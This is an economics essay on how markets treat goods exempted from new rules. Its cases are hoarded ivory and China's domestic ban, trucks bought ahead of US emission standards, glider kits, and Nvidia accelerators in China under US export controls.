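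A government with its own stockpile can discourage the speculators by threatening to sell, much as official gold reserves restrained the gold price. For this reason 't Sas-Rolfes advises governments against burning seized ivory. Sosnowski and colleagues found that prices tended to be higher in years when governments destroyed more ivory, but they had only nine years of data on destruction and the correlation was not statistically significant.

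In a related model by Mason, Bulte and Horan, one dealer is large enough to influence the price. Poachers keep killing elephants until the price just covers the cost of finding the next one, and that cost rises as elephants become rare. The dealer can sell his stock at once, or buy more from poachers until few elephants remain and he controls most of the ivory. He chooses whichever plan has the higher present value. 't Sas-Rolfes thinks the model fits elephants poorly because many rival dealers hold ivory and extinction would take decades.

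Speculators in China probably hoarded ivory, but the evidence is indirect and the amount is unknown. Up to 200 tonnes of illegal ivory a year may have been entering the country between 2009 and 2014, or about 20,000 tusks at 10 kilograms each. China's legal factories were processing only 28 to 30 tusks a month. By 2013 they had used less than 14 of the 18 tonnes the government had allocated to them, and there were too few trained carvers for them to expand quickly. Some of the rest must have gone to illegal workshops, whose output nobody has measured. The import estimate also depends on an assumption about what share of smuggled ivory officials seize.

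### How poaching responds to the price

For ivory, the main form of leakage is poaching, so it matters how strongly poachers respond to higher prices. A simple comparison of prices and poaching can't show this, because high prices encourage poaching, but more poaching also adds to supply and lowers prices. Do and colleagues therefore used the price of gold, since they needed something that moved the ivory price without directly affecting poachers.

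Do and colleagues start from Hotelling's rule, which should apply to gold as well as ivory because people store both. Changes in interest rates and in demand for stores of value should move both prices, but the gold market is far too large for elephant poachers to influence. They therefore predicted ivory prices from gold prices, then measured how poaching varied with the predicted prices. They took their poaching data from rangers' records of the proportion of dead elephants that poachers had killed.

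Researchers found that a 10% fall in the ivory price reduces poaching by about 4%, and that African prices move almost one for one with Chinese prices. On these estimates, the fall in the Chinese price from $2,100 a kilogram in early 2014 to $730 in early 2017 should have cut poaching by about 34%.

The estimate depends on how Do and colleagues treat long-run trends. Gold prices, ivory prices and poaching all rose during the 2000s, possibly for separate reasons. When they allow for a steady trend, poaching's response to Chinese prices drops from 4% to about 2%, and its response to African prices disappears. At the lower figure, the same price fall would cut poaching by only about 21%.

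Either way, supply responds weakly, so a surge in demand mostly raises the price and brings in relatively few extra tusks. This fits the steep rise in prices before 2014. American gun makers responded far more strongly in 1994, when they roughly doubled output before the deadline.

### The 2008 sale

Supporters of the 2008 sale expected legal ivory to take customers from poachers. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, show that even in theory each tonne of legal ivory displaces less than a tonne of illegal ivory. The buyers who switch lower the black-market price, which attracts other buyers. If supply changes by s% and demand by d% when the price changes by 1%, then Q tonnes of legal ivory reduce illegal output by

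Q × s / (s + d).

The sale had little chance of undercutting poachers because China released only about 5 tonnes of the ivory a year. Every 100 tonnes of legal ivory would displace about 29 tonnes of illegal ivory, given the supply response of 0.4 from Do and colleagues and an assumed demand response of 1. China's 5 tonnes would therefore displace about 1.4 tonnes of an illegal trade of perhaps 150 to 200 tonnes.

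But Hsiang and Sekar argue that the sale also made ivory more respectable to buy and made smuggling easier, because illegal tusks could pass as legal ones. They compared rangers' records from before and after the announcement in July 2008. They estimate that poaching jumped by about 66% and smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. They found no similar jump in natural elephant deaths, the poaching of other species, or Chinese purchases of other precious materials.

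The statistician Fiona Underwood reran the analysis and gave more weight to sites where rangers had found more carcasses. The jump disappeared, leaving only a steady upward trend. *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, by Do, Levchenko and Ma, then showed that the jump occurred only at small sites. At 24 of the 77 sites, rangers found fewer than three carcasses a year on average, so reclassifying one animal could double the measured rate of poaching. Seven large sites accounted for more than half of all recorded poached elephants. Changing the recorded cause of death for seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses from 2008 made the jump statistically insignificant. Rangers had also received new training around that time, which may have led them to classify more deaths as poaching.

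Hsiang and Sekar published a reply in August 2016, and their 2019 revision keeps the 66% estimate. Underwood answered the reply, insisting that the analysis did not properly account for the properties of the data. In *Speculating an Ivory Fire Sale*, a 2016 study of ivory speculators in China, Harvey, Alden and Wu found her answer particularly strong.

Neither Chinese nor African prices show a break in 2008, which is a further difficulty for Hsiang and Sekar. Their theory allows for a flat price in China, since stronger demand would raise the black-market price while cheaper smuggling would lower it. But cheaper smuggling should also have let traders pay poachers more, and African prices don't show that. The data do not support a sudden 66% jump in poaching across Africa as a whole, though poaching did accelerate after 2009. Possible causes include the sale, Chinese incomes and low interest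 rates.

### How legal stock hides new ivory

The argument that legal ivory provides cover for poached ivory does not depend on the 2008 estimate. A licensed dealer with some legal tusks can sell a carving and replace it with a poached tusk. If inspectors check only the total, the legal stock never appears to run out. Hong Kong's 100 tonnes may have lasted so long because dealers were waiting for better prices, but the records would look the same if they were replacing what they sold with new tusks. Importers of old gun magazines could have exploited the 1994 US exemption in a similar way.

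There is direct evidence of laundering in China. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2011 investigation by the International Fund for Animal Welfare, a campaign group, which found 57 licensed shops and factories and estimated that at least 34 of them laundered illegal ivory. They also describe a licensed trader named Chen who arranged to buy 7.68 tonnes from a smuggling network and went to prison. His order was about 1.5 times the annual quota for all of China's legal factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that up to 90% of the ivory circulating in China was illegal.

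Traders can also pass off elephant ivory as mammoth ivory, which is legal to trade and comes from tusks exposed by melting permafrost in Siberia. A 2014 survey found extensive evidence of this. China's imports of mammoth ivory grew from 17.3 tonnes in 1997 to 95 tonnes in 2012.

Mammoth ivory also competes with elephant ivory. Farah and Boyce estimate that it lowered the price of elephant ivory by $80 to $120 a kilogram. They also claim that it prevented a great deal of poaching, but Harvey and colleagues regard this as essentially conjecture. A lawful substitute can therefore hold down the price of a banned good while also helping smugglers hide it.

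Laundering weakens the link between the size of the exempt stock and its price, because when buyers can't tell old ivory from new, the price depends on how much of either reaches them. In *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk*, Hsiang told Princeton University that governments should either ban the trade entirely or try to get legal ivory off the market.

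### China closes its market

China said in May 2015 that it would end domestic ivory sales, and it repeated the commitment jointly with the United States that September. The American ban took effect in mid-2016, and China's was complete by the end of 2017. China's ban ended legal sales of old ivory there, whereas the 1989 ban had not restricted domestic sales.

The price of raw ivory in China was $2,100 a kilogram in early 2014, about $1,100 in late 2015 and $730 in early 2017, without adjustment for inflation. Nearly three-quarters of the fall happened by late 2015. It began in mid-2014, well before the announcement, and Chinese demand for luxury goods was already weakening by then. In Vietnam, prices had been declining since about 2010. The prospect of a ban can't have started the fall, but it may well have deepened it, especially after 2015. Prices in China fell by another third between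 late 2015 and early 2017, while legal shops were still open, as one would expect if dealers were anticipating the deadline.

In 2016, Harvey and colleagues worked out how speculators should respond to a ban. They had no data on the size of private stockpiles, so they assumed there were two groups, a few large criminal syndicates and many small investors. A syndicate that believes the ban will be permanent and enforced should sell its ivory quickly, at home or abroad. If it expects the ban to end after ten years, it should hold its stock and buy more, because poaching will have made ivory scarcer by the time legal sales resume. Harvey and colleagues therefore urged China to make the ban indefinite and start it as soon as possible.

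A temporary Chinese ban would have given ivory holders a strong reason to wait, because they would have had no lawful buyers until it ended. The ten-year limit on the US assault weapons ban instead gave dealers a reason to sell before it expired, because they could lawfully sell while it lasted.

Chinese dealers could also move their stock abroad. Harvey and colleagues expected prices in Vietnam to rise as buyers looked for ivory there, and were puzzled to find that in 2015 a small tusk cost about $1,100 a kilogram in both China and Vietnam. This is less surprising if ivory crosses the border easily and many of the final buyers are Chinese, because a fall in Chinese demand would then lower prices in both countries. Hong Kong had also announced a ban but did not plan to complete it until 2021, which Harvey and colleagues considered too slow because traders could use the city as cover in the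 meantime.

A tusk bought in China in 1989 and sold at the 2014 price would have returned about 5.7% a year after inflation, close to what Hotelling's rule would lead a patient investor to expect. At the 2017 price, the return was 1.4% a year before storage costs, and by the end of that year the owner could no longer legally sell the tusk. Prices seem to have stayed weak since. *Why we should burn the ivory* (Harvey, 2024), which argues for destroying stockpiles, refers to "significant global and local ivory price declines".

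## Heavy trucks bought before stricter emission standards

US emission standards for diesel trucks apply to new engines. A haulage firm that bought a truck in 2006 could keep driving it after a much tighter standard began in 2007, and so could anyone who bought it second-hand. Unlike machine guns for civilians and R-12, trucks stayed in production, so a firm that missed the deadline could buy a new one with a cleaner engine, which the industry expected to cost $7,000 to $10,000 more. Many buyers regarded the cleaner engine as a cost, and the size of that cost limits how much extra an older truck can be worth.

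### What the standards added

The standards EPA finalised in 2001 cut the limit on soot particles from 0.1 to 0.01 grams per horsepower-hour of engine work. The limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form smog, fell from 2.4 to 0.2 grams. Engine makers had to meet the particle limit in 2007, mostly by adding an exhaust filter, but had until 2010 to phase in the NOx limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, says in its post *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic Just a Bunch of Hot* that most of them put off the NOx equipment until 2010.

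That equipment was usually selective catalytic reduction, which sprays a urea solution called diesel exhaust fluid into the exhaust so that a catalyst can turn NOx into nitrogen and water. The driver has to keep refilling the fluid, and if it runs out or the system fails, software reduces the engine's power or the truck's speed.

EPA expected the 2007 standard to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins 2017, *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*). Buyers also worried that the unfamiliar equipment needed to meet the standard would break down.

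Regulators often exempt existing trucks because adding emission controls to a working truck tends to cost more than building them into a new one. The federal exemption for trucks had no end date, and neither did the one for old lawnmowers.

### How many trucks firms bought early

Lam and Bausell (2007) studied an earlier deadline. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, EPA found in 1998 that some engine makers were violating its standards, and those makers agreed to meet the 2004 standard by October 2002. Lam and Bausell used US and Canadian production data from 1992 to 2003 and allowed for economic growth, fuel prices, truck prices and the season. They found that production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before the deadline, or 1.2 to 1.4 months of extra output. They didn't measure the effect on later sales, so their result can't show whether firms bought more trucks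 or only bought them sooner.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins studied monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class, before and after the 2007 deadline, using data from 1991 to 2015. They had no good comparison market, because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time and Mexico followed a year later. Instead, they compared actual sales with the sales they would expect given GDP, oil prices, the year and the season.

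Heavy truck sales were 4,452 a month above the expected level for the seven months before the standard and 5,226 a month below it for the seven months after. Sales averaged 14,367 a month, so the increase was 31% of normal sales and the decrease was 36%. The published version of *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) gives the total increase as 31,164 trucks, and the monthly decrease adds up to 36,582. The difference between the monthly increase and decrease is not statistically significant, so pre-buying seems to have moved sales forward without changing the total number of trucks sold.

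Other estimates of the same rush are much larger. In March 2007, Heavy Duty Trucking's *2007 truck market buy lease or wait* reported that analysts put it at about 55,000 trucks, many of them bought by large haulage firms. The dealers' lobby NADA cites a survey by the consultancy NERA with a figure nearly twice as high.

| Estimate | Extra trucks before | Fewer trucks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | 31,164 (seven months) | 36,582 (seven months) |
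| Analysts in March 2007 | About 55,000 | – |
| NERA, cited by NADA | 104,077 (2005–2006) | 149,272 (2007–2008) |

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins criticise the industry studies for ignoring the economy and the oil price. Freight was booming in 2006 and the country was in recession by 2008, so a simple comparison of those years overstates the effect of the standard.

Their estimate has weaknesses too. They date the standard to July 2007, although the trade press placed the rush in 2006. FleetOwner's *Light/Medium Market* (2006) reported that sales for January to October 2006 were 12.6% ahead of the year before. The two accounts may be compatible, because dealers had stocked up on trucks with 2006 engines and could sell them well into 2007. But the model includes a separate average for each calendar year, so the estimate would miss a rush spread evenly over 2006. Eleven of the fourteen months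 in the comparison fall in 2007, so that year's average also helps to make the surge and the slump look alike.

The totals also depend on the number of months compared. With five months on each side, the surge is about 11,000 trucks and the slump 48,000. With six months, the surge is 44,000 and the slump 24,000. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins attribute this to the oil price, which rose 66% in 2007 and whose effect is hard to separate from that of the standard over such short periods. The evidence for a rush is good, but it is less certain that the slump exactly cancelled it.

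ERM (2022), a consultancy's study, disputes that these rushes mattered. It compares heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and finds no evidence of an effect on manufacturing jobs around the 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014 standards. Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, which forecasts truck sales, called this nonsense in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says 'No Evidence' of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had already rejected cars and light trucks as a comparison, because fuel prices and the economy affect the two markets differently. A rush may also barely change the number of jobs, since a factory can meet a few months of extra demand with overtime.

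### Which standards made firms hurry

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong shock around the 1998, 2002 or 2010 standards. Their 2002 finding seems to conflict with Lam and Bausell's result, though one study measures sales and the other production. NADA reports that the rush in 2009 was weaker than the one before 2007, as Vieth had predicted in Trailer/Body Builders' *2010 pre-buy won't be as robust* (2008).

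The 2007 standard was the most expensive of the four for manufacturers, and it relied on equipment that many haulage firms had never used. The other standards generally required technology that was already available. Buyers who fear breakdowns can therefore rush to buy trucks before a standard takes effect, even if the price rises only moderately.

Buyers have less reason to avoid a required feature if it saves them more than it costs. EPA expected its later greenhouse gas standards to raise truck prices but save owners even more in fuel, so Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins predicted no rush to buy trucks before the standards took effect.

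### How pre-buying competes away the gain

A firm gets a windfall if it buys a truck and an unexpected emission standard follows. The standard makes new trucks more expensive, so firms buy fewer, the fleet shrinks and freight rates rise. The firm then earns the higher rates with a truck it bought at the old price.

If firms see the standard coming, they buy early to try to get this windfall. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, each extra truck lowers freight rates, and firms keep buying until the low rates before and just after the deadline offset the high rates later, so the last firm to buy early gains nothing overall. The extra trucks also make the oldest trucks unprofitable, and owners scrap those early.

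This result depends on factories supplying as many trucks as firms want at a steady price. US gun makers came close to meeting that condition in 1994, but firms that bought trucks early risked less than the rifle dealers did, because they could still use the trucks to haul freight.

Neither study tested whether a 2006 truck later sold for more second-hand than a comparable 2007 one. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins counted new trucks and drew their conclusions about used ones from theory. The cost figures suggest an upper limit on any premium for the older truck. EPA's estimates of the extra purchase and running costs of the newer one add up to $7,830, and the industry estimated a price increase of up to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. A buyer would pay a premium above those amounts only if he expected the new equipment to cause expensive breakdowns, and the premium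 had to shrink as the older truck wore out.

### The Gruenspecht effect

When a rule adds a cost only to new units, old units become more valuable and their owners keep them longer. The economist Howard Gruenspecht described this in 1982 for car emission standards, and it is now called the Gruenspecht effect.

Suppose a truck costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10%, and running costs rise steadily with age until the owner scraps the truck after ten years. A surprise standard then adds $10,000 to the price of a new truck. Firms will buy new trucks again only once freight rates have risen enough to earn each truck about $1,560 more a year, which repays the extra cost. Old trucks earn this extra money too, and it covers their rising running costs for about seven more months, so owners scrap them after ten years and seven months.

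The table shows what trucks of different ages are worth in this example before the standard and once freight rates have fully adjusted.

| Age of truck | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, without the feature | $100,000 | $110,000 | 10% |
| 5 years | $29,000 | $35,300 | 22% |
| 8 years | $5,100 | $8,300 | 62% |

The newest exempt trucks gain the most value in absolute terms, but the oldest gain the most in proportion to their value. Owners therefore have the strongest new reason to keep the oldest trucks, which are the ones a regulator most wants off the road.

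The best-known estimate of this effect is for American passenger cars. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, found that a 10% rise in a used car's value reduces scrapping by about 7%, so owners who would otherwise scrap 10% of their old cars in a year would scrap about 9.3%. Under fuel-economy standards, this response cancels 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings. The figures may not apply to trucks, whose owners are mostly firms that compare revenue with repair bills.

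*A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) compares EPA's assumptions for the 2007 rules with what had happened by 2022. It finds that EPA underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons. Delayed scrapping may explain part of the underestimate, but the comparison also covers sales, mileage and emission rates.

### Glider kits

An owner who keeps an old truck longer still has a worn cab and frame. A glider kit replaces them. It is a new truck without an engine, usually consisting of a cab, frame and front axle, and a workshop fits it with a rebuilt older engine.

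The legal gap arose because the NOx and particle standards depended on the engine's age, not the truck's. A rebuilt 2002 engine had to meet only the 2002 standards, even in a newly assembled truck. Glider kits had long been a way to reuse a good engine after a crash. After the 2007 and 2010 standards took effect, the kits also let buyers get a nearly new truck without a particle filter or exhaust fluid. EPA estimates that annual glider sales rose from several hundred in the mid-2000s to about 10,000 by 2015. The later figure is roughly 6% of average annual truck sales between 1991 and 2015.

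EPA closed most of the gap in its 2016 greenhouse gas rule for trucks. From 2018, a small manufacturer could fit non-compliant engines in no more than 300 gliders a year, or fewer if it had built fewer in its best year between 2010 and 2014. Under a new administration, EPA proposed repealing the limits in November 2017. In July 2018, on his last day as head of EPA, Scott Pruitt promised not to enforce them for the time being. His successor withdrew the promise later that month, after environmental groups and several states had gone to court, and the limits stayed in force.

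Glider kits make an exempt stock shrink more slowly, because the exempt engine can outlast several trucks. Registered auto sears are similar, since the sear carries the legal status and its owner can move it from one gun to another. A regulator who exempts old goods therefore has to decide which component carries the exemption and how often someone may rebuild around it.

### Orders before the 2027 standard

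In January 2023 EPA set another NOx standard, due to cut the limit from 0.2 grams to 0.035 on January 1, 2027. As first written, it also extended the emissions warranty to 450,000 miles and required emissions equipment to last longer. In May 2026, Truck News' *Low-NOx rules still coming in 2027, but key details remain in flux* put the expected extra cost at $8,000 to $15,000 a truck. An executive at the truck maker International said roughly half of the projected increase came from the warranty and durability terms rather than hardware.

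Buyers waited at first. Many fleets cut their spending in 2025 while EPA reconsidered the rule and the government introduced tariffs on trucks. In November 2025 word spread that EPA would keep the date and the limit but drop the longer warranty. Orders in North America more than doubled the next month to 42,200, the highest since October 2022, according to The Trucker's *FTR*, which reports estimates by the forecasting firm FTR. FTR attributed most of the jump to postponed orders and the start of a modest pre-buy. ACT Research credited a firmer economy, ageing fleets and the certainty of higher costs in 2027, as The Trucker's *ACT* reports. Uncertainty about the rule had made fleets wait, and they began to order early once they were fairly sure new trucks would cost more.

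Orders through July 2026 were 120% above those for the same months of 2025, a weak year. The rush ended more than four months before the deadline because the factories were full. FleetOwner's *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* reports that manufacturers had about 35,000 more orders for the second half of 2026 than they could build. That excess is larger than Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's estimate of the whole 2007 pre-buy. Not all of those buyers were trying to avoid the standard, since freight rates were also rising. But with factory slots short, firms could not buy enough trucks to eliminate the whole gain from owning one with a 2026 engine, so those trucks may keep some premium.

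### Paying a penalty to keep the old engine

A change to the rule will probably keep that premium small. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), announced on July 9, would keep the NOx limit but leave warranty periods as they are and delay the longer durability requirement until 2030. EPA estimates the changes would save up to $6,000 a truck. The proposal would also let manufacturers sell certain engines that exceed the limit if they pay a penalty on each one.

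FTR analyst Dan Moyer told Guthrie, in *FTR*, that manufacturers could keep building current engines indefinitely under such penalties. FTR expects the penalty to add $6,000 to $7,000 to the price of a truck, compared with $8,000 to $12,000 for a fully compliant engine, according to The Trucker's *Class 8 preliminary net orders up in September*. The penalty would therefore cap the premium for a 2026 truck at about $7,000, because buyers could pay the same amount extra for a new truck with the same kind of engine. The cap is looser for customers of any manufacturer that doesn't offer the old engines, and at least one manufacturer plans to sell only compliant ones.

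Truck News' *Industry reaction mixed to EPA's updated NOx proposal* reports that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small operators, asked EPA to keep the original rule's 450,000-mile warranty because its members had suffered repeated breakdowns under earlier standards. A long warranty makes a new truck less risky to own, which weakens the case for an old one.

EPA also wants to end the limits on power or speed that take effect in new trucks when the exhaust-fluid system fails. In August 2025 it asked manufacturers to soften these limits in existing trucks through new software. These changes should lower the premium on pre-2010 trucks, since avoiding trouble with the exhaust-fluid system is one of the main reasons to own one.

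The table shows how orders changed while fleets waited for the final rule. FTR's October figure is its three-month total minus its September and November estimates.

| Month | FTR | ACT Research |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 42,200 | – |
| July 2026 | 22,000 | – |
| August 2026 | 18,200 | 16,800 |
| September 2026 | 21,300 | 18,700 |
| October 2026 | 13,800 | 13,500 |
| November 2026 | 50,100 | 57,100 |

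According to Guthrie's *ACT*, ACT Research blamed the October low in orders, 45% below the year before, on fleets being unable to plan without knowing the rules or their cost. The November total was the highest ACT had ever recorded, though EPA had not yet settled the rule. The November orders can't have been a rush for exempt trucks, because the 2026 build slots had sold out months earlier. In FleetOwner's *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon*, analysts said that fleets needed to replace ageing trucks, that freight rates had improved, and that manufacturers had begun taking orders for later in 2027.

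Orders therefore did not collapse after the pre-buy, though deliveries could still slump in 2027. FTR had suggested in July that the proposed penalties might make the decline longer and shallower than the declines after earlier deadlines.

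## Nvidia accelerators in China under US export controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China without a licence, but owners kept using the chips already in Chinese data centres. This is the closest case to a rule that would leave existing accelerators alone and change what Nvidia may ship next.

The ban alone did not keep prices high. In September 2024, small Chinese cloud firms rented out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with $10 in the US, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Late in 2025, a server with eight B300s, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, cost only about 13% more in China than in the US, based on Reuters figures in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. A year later, Chinese dealers were asking five to six times the US price,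 according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Four years of rules

| Date | Decision | Effect on supply to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US requires licences for the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells the slower A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | US extends the limits to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20, with much less computing power |
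| April 2025 | US requires licences for the H20 | H20 shipments stop |
| July–August 2025 | US agrees to license the H20 after all, for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages purchases |
| December 2025–January 2026 | US allows case-by-case sales of the H200 | Chinese customs block the chips at first |
| November 16–19, 2026 | US restricts foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms | Renting abroad becomes harder |
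| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed H200-class chips | Licensed H200 supply stops |

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the terms of its export licences. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers, outside testers in the US had to check the chips, and chips that passed through the US on the way to China faced a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Chinese customs was told to block the chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. For most of 2026, then, Beijing did as much as Washington to keep the H200 scarce in China.

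### Buying ahead of the deadlines

In late August 2022, about six weeks before the general rule, Nvidia learned that it would need licences for the A100 and H100, which left Chinese buyers little time to stock up. Nvidia warned investors that $400 million of Chinese sales that quarter were at risk.

Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba anticipated the 2023 rule. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that they had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The first order works out at $10,000 a chip, roughly the normal price of an A100, so the firms paid Nvidia no visible premium to buy before the ban. After the US banned sales of the A800 to China in October, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel up to $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024, so much of the second order probably never arrived.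 Tencent still told investors in November 2023 that it had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model.

The H20 rush was larger. According to The Information, a technology news site, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese firms ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Some of these orders reflected excitement about DeepSeek's new models rather than pre-buying. For the quarter to April 27, Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the licence requirement and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It also took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20 stock and supplies it could no longer use. As with truck makers in 2026, production and delivery times limited how much buyers could get before the deadline.

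These were mostly firms that run AI services and wanted the chips for their own work. The largest idle stock of 2026 instead built up because China withheld import approval. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. This was not hoarding in the usual sense, but mainland dealers had to consider what would happen to their prices if Beijing let the chips in.

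It is unclear who owned those chips. In the quarter to October 25, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would pay for 80,000 H200s, which is consistent with deliveries of 10,000 to each of several firms but far below 600,000. Either Nvidia or its partners still owned most of the stock, Nvidia had recorded the sales elsewhere, or Reuters' two sources overstated the number.

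ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The export rules allow this weaker product. After losing access to the A800 and the H20, the companies had reason to order a permitted chip early, though growing demand for AI would also explain large orders.

### Prices in China and abroad

Only some of these chips resemble grandfathered stock. Chinese firms lawfully imported A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s before the rule that restricted each chip. The B200 and B300 came later and were never lawful to export to China without a licence, so nearly all of those in China got there through leakage. They are relevant here because they compete with the older chips for the same buyers.

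The table combines the sources above with several others. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s"), in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, follows brokers in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university's purchase, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) repeats prices that three resellers gave the South China Morning Post. The B200 prices come from Wu and Olcott's Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025). Every server in the table holds eight chips, except possibly the A100 servers of 2025 and 2026, whose source doesn't give the number. A dash means the source gives no comparable foreign price.

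| Date | Item | Price in China | Price abroad | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 chip | $20,000 | $10,000 | Vendors' asks | Reuters |
| May 2024 | H20 server | 1.1–1.3m yuan | Made for China | Distributors' prices | Reuters |
| September 2024 | A100 server, rent | $6 an hour | $10 an hour | Small clouds' rates | GZERO Media |
| Early 2025 | H100 server, rent | 75,000 yuan a month | – | Reported rate | MIT Technology Review |
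| July 2025 | B200 server | 3–3.5m yuan | About a third less | Traders' prices | Wu and Olcott |
| Late 2025 | A100 server | 200,000 yuan | – | Traders' prices | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4m yuan | $500,000 | Industry sources | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7m yuan | $550,000 | Industry sources | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 server, rent | Up to 190,000 yuan a month | – | One-year contract | The Standard |
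| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan | – | Traders' prices | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8m yuan | $400,000 | Traders' prices | Tom's Hardware |
| September 8, 2026 | B300 server | 10.3m yuan | $550,000 | Purchase contract | Caijing |
| October 10, 2026 | B300 server | Over 17m yuan | $550,000 | Dealers' asks | Caijing |
| October 21, 2026 | H200 card | 437,350 yuan | – | Procurement result | EconoTimes |
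| Late October 2026 | H200 server | Over 6m yuan | – | Quote | CNA |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3–3.4m | $500,000–600,000 | Dealers' asks | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | B300 server | 22m yuan | $770,000–1.2m | Resellers' prices | Freedom Bunker |

A dollar bought about 7 yuan in late 2025 and 6.7 in autumn 2026. The US price of a B300 server is uncertain because configurations differ and the US price in the table's last row comes from third-party listings. Based on those listings, the Chinese price was only 2.5 to 4 times the US price.

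The A100 is the closest equivalent here to a pre-ban magazine, and its price fell before it rose. In late 2025, A100 servers sold for about $3,500 per chip, assuming they held the usual eight. That was less than a fifth of what Shenzhen vendors had asked for a chip alone in 2023. By June 2026 the price had tripled to as much as $11,000 per chip, slightly more than an A100 normally cost when it was current. B300 prices only doubled over the same months. Trucks show the same pattern under the Gruenspecht effect, with the oldest gaining the most in proportion to their value.

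### Dealers' quotes and actual sales

Most of the highest prices are asking prices, and many of the people quoting them had nothing to sell. Caijing describes a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 after hearing that somebody there had B300s. He found 40 or 50 people outside a hotel, all of them middlemen. One owner did seem to have a machine but would sell it only to a buyer who also signed for eight more, to be delivered later. After two months the broker had made no sales.

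The September 8 contract is better evidence. It set a price of 10.3 million yuan per B300 server, including tax, for delivery in four to eight weeks, while dealers were asking over 15 million for immediate delivery. If the seller gave the servers to someone else, he would owe the buyer 30% of the contract value, or about 3.1 million yuan per server, so he would gain by breaking the contract if he could get more than 13.4 million elsewhere. If buyers were really paying 15 million, he already had a reason to default when he signed.

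So either few people were paying the spot price, or the buyer had bought a promise the seller was unlikely to keep, or both. The broker told Caijing that the machines were on the spot market because sellers had defaulted on earlier contracts. Buyers also can't count on a court to enforce a contract for smuggled goods, so they should pay less for a promise of delivery than for a machine they can take away. A price between the contract and the asks, of 10.3 to 15 million yuan, would be about three to four times the US price.

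The university's purchase of two H200 cards suggests that quotes for the H200 are higher than actual sale prices. Eight cards at the university's price would come to 3.5 million yuan, while the quote for an eight-chip server was over 6 million. Part of the gap is due to differences in the product, because a server also needs processors, memory and networking, and its chips may be a different version from the separate cards.

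Large sales do take place. *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* (Lin and Hawkins, 2026) reports one company's holdings. The New York Times described a $103 million delivery in 2024 of servers containing more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or roughly $50,000 per chip including the server.

The offers from November 2026 are the least reliable. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* relays a New York Post report on sellers who advertised B300 servers at that price on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. The newspaper couldn't verify the offers, and people in the trade warned that many came from middlemen or scammers. One trader predicted a price of $4.5 million within two months, according to UDN's *美打擊晶片走私導致價格飆漲 輝達設備在中國喊價300萬美元*, a Taiwanese account of the same report. A seller who fully believed this prediction would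 not accept $3 million unless they badly needed the money or feared losing the server.

### Why the premium nearly disappeared

Smuggling was the main reason chips were cheap in China in 2024 and 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on scattered reports and assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported.

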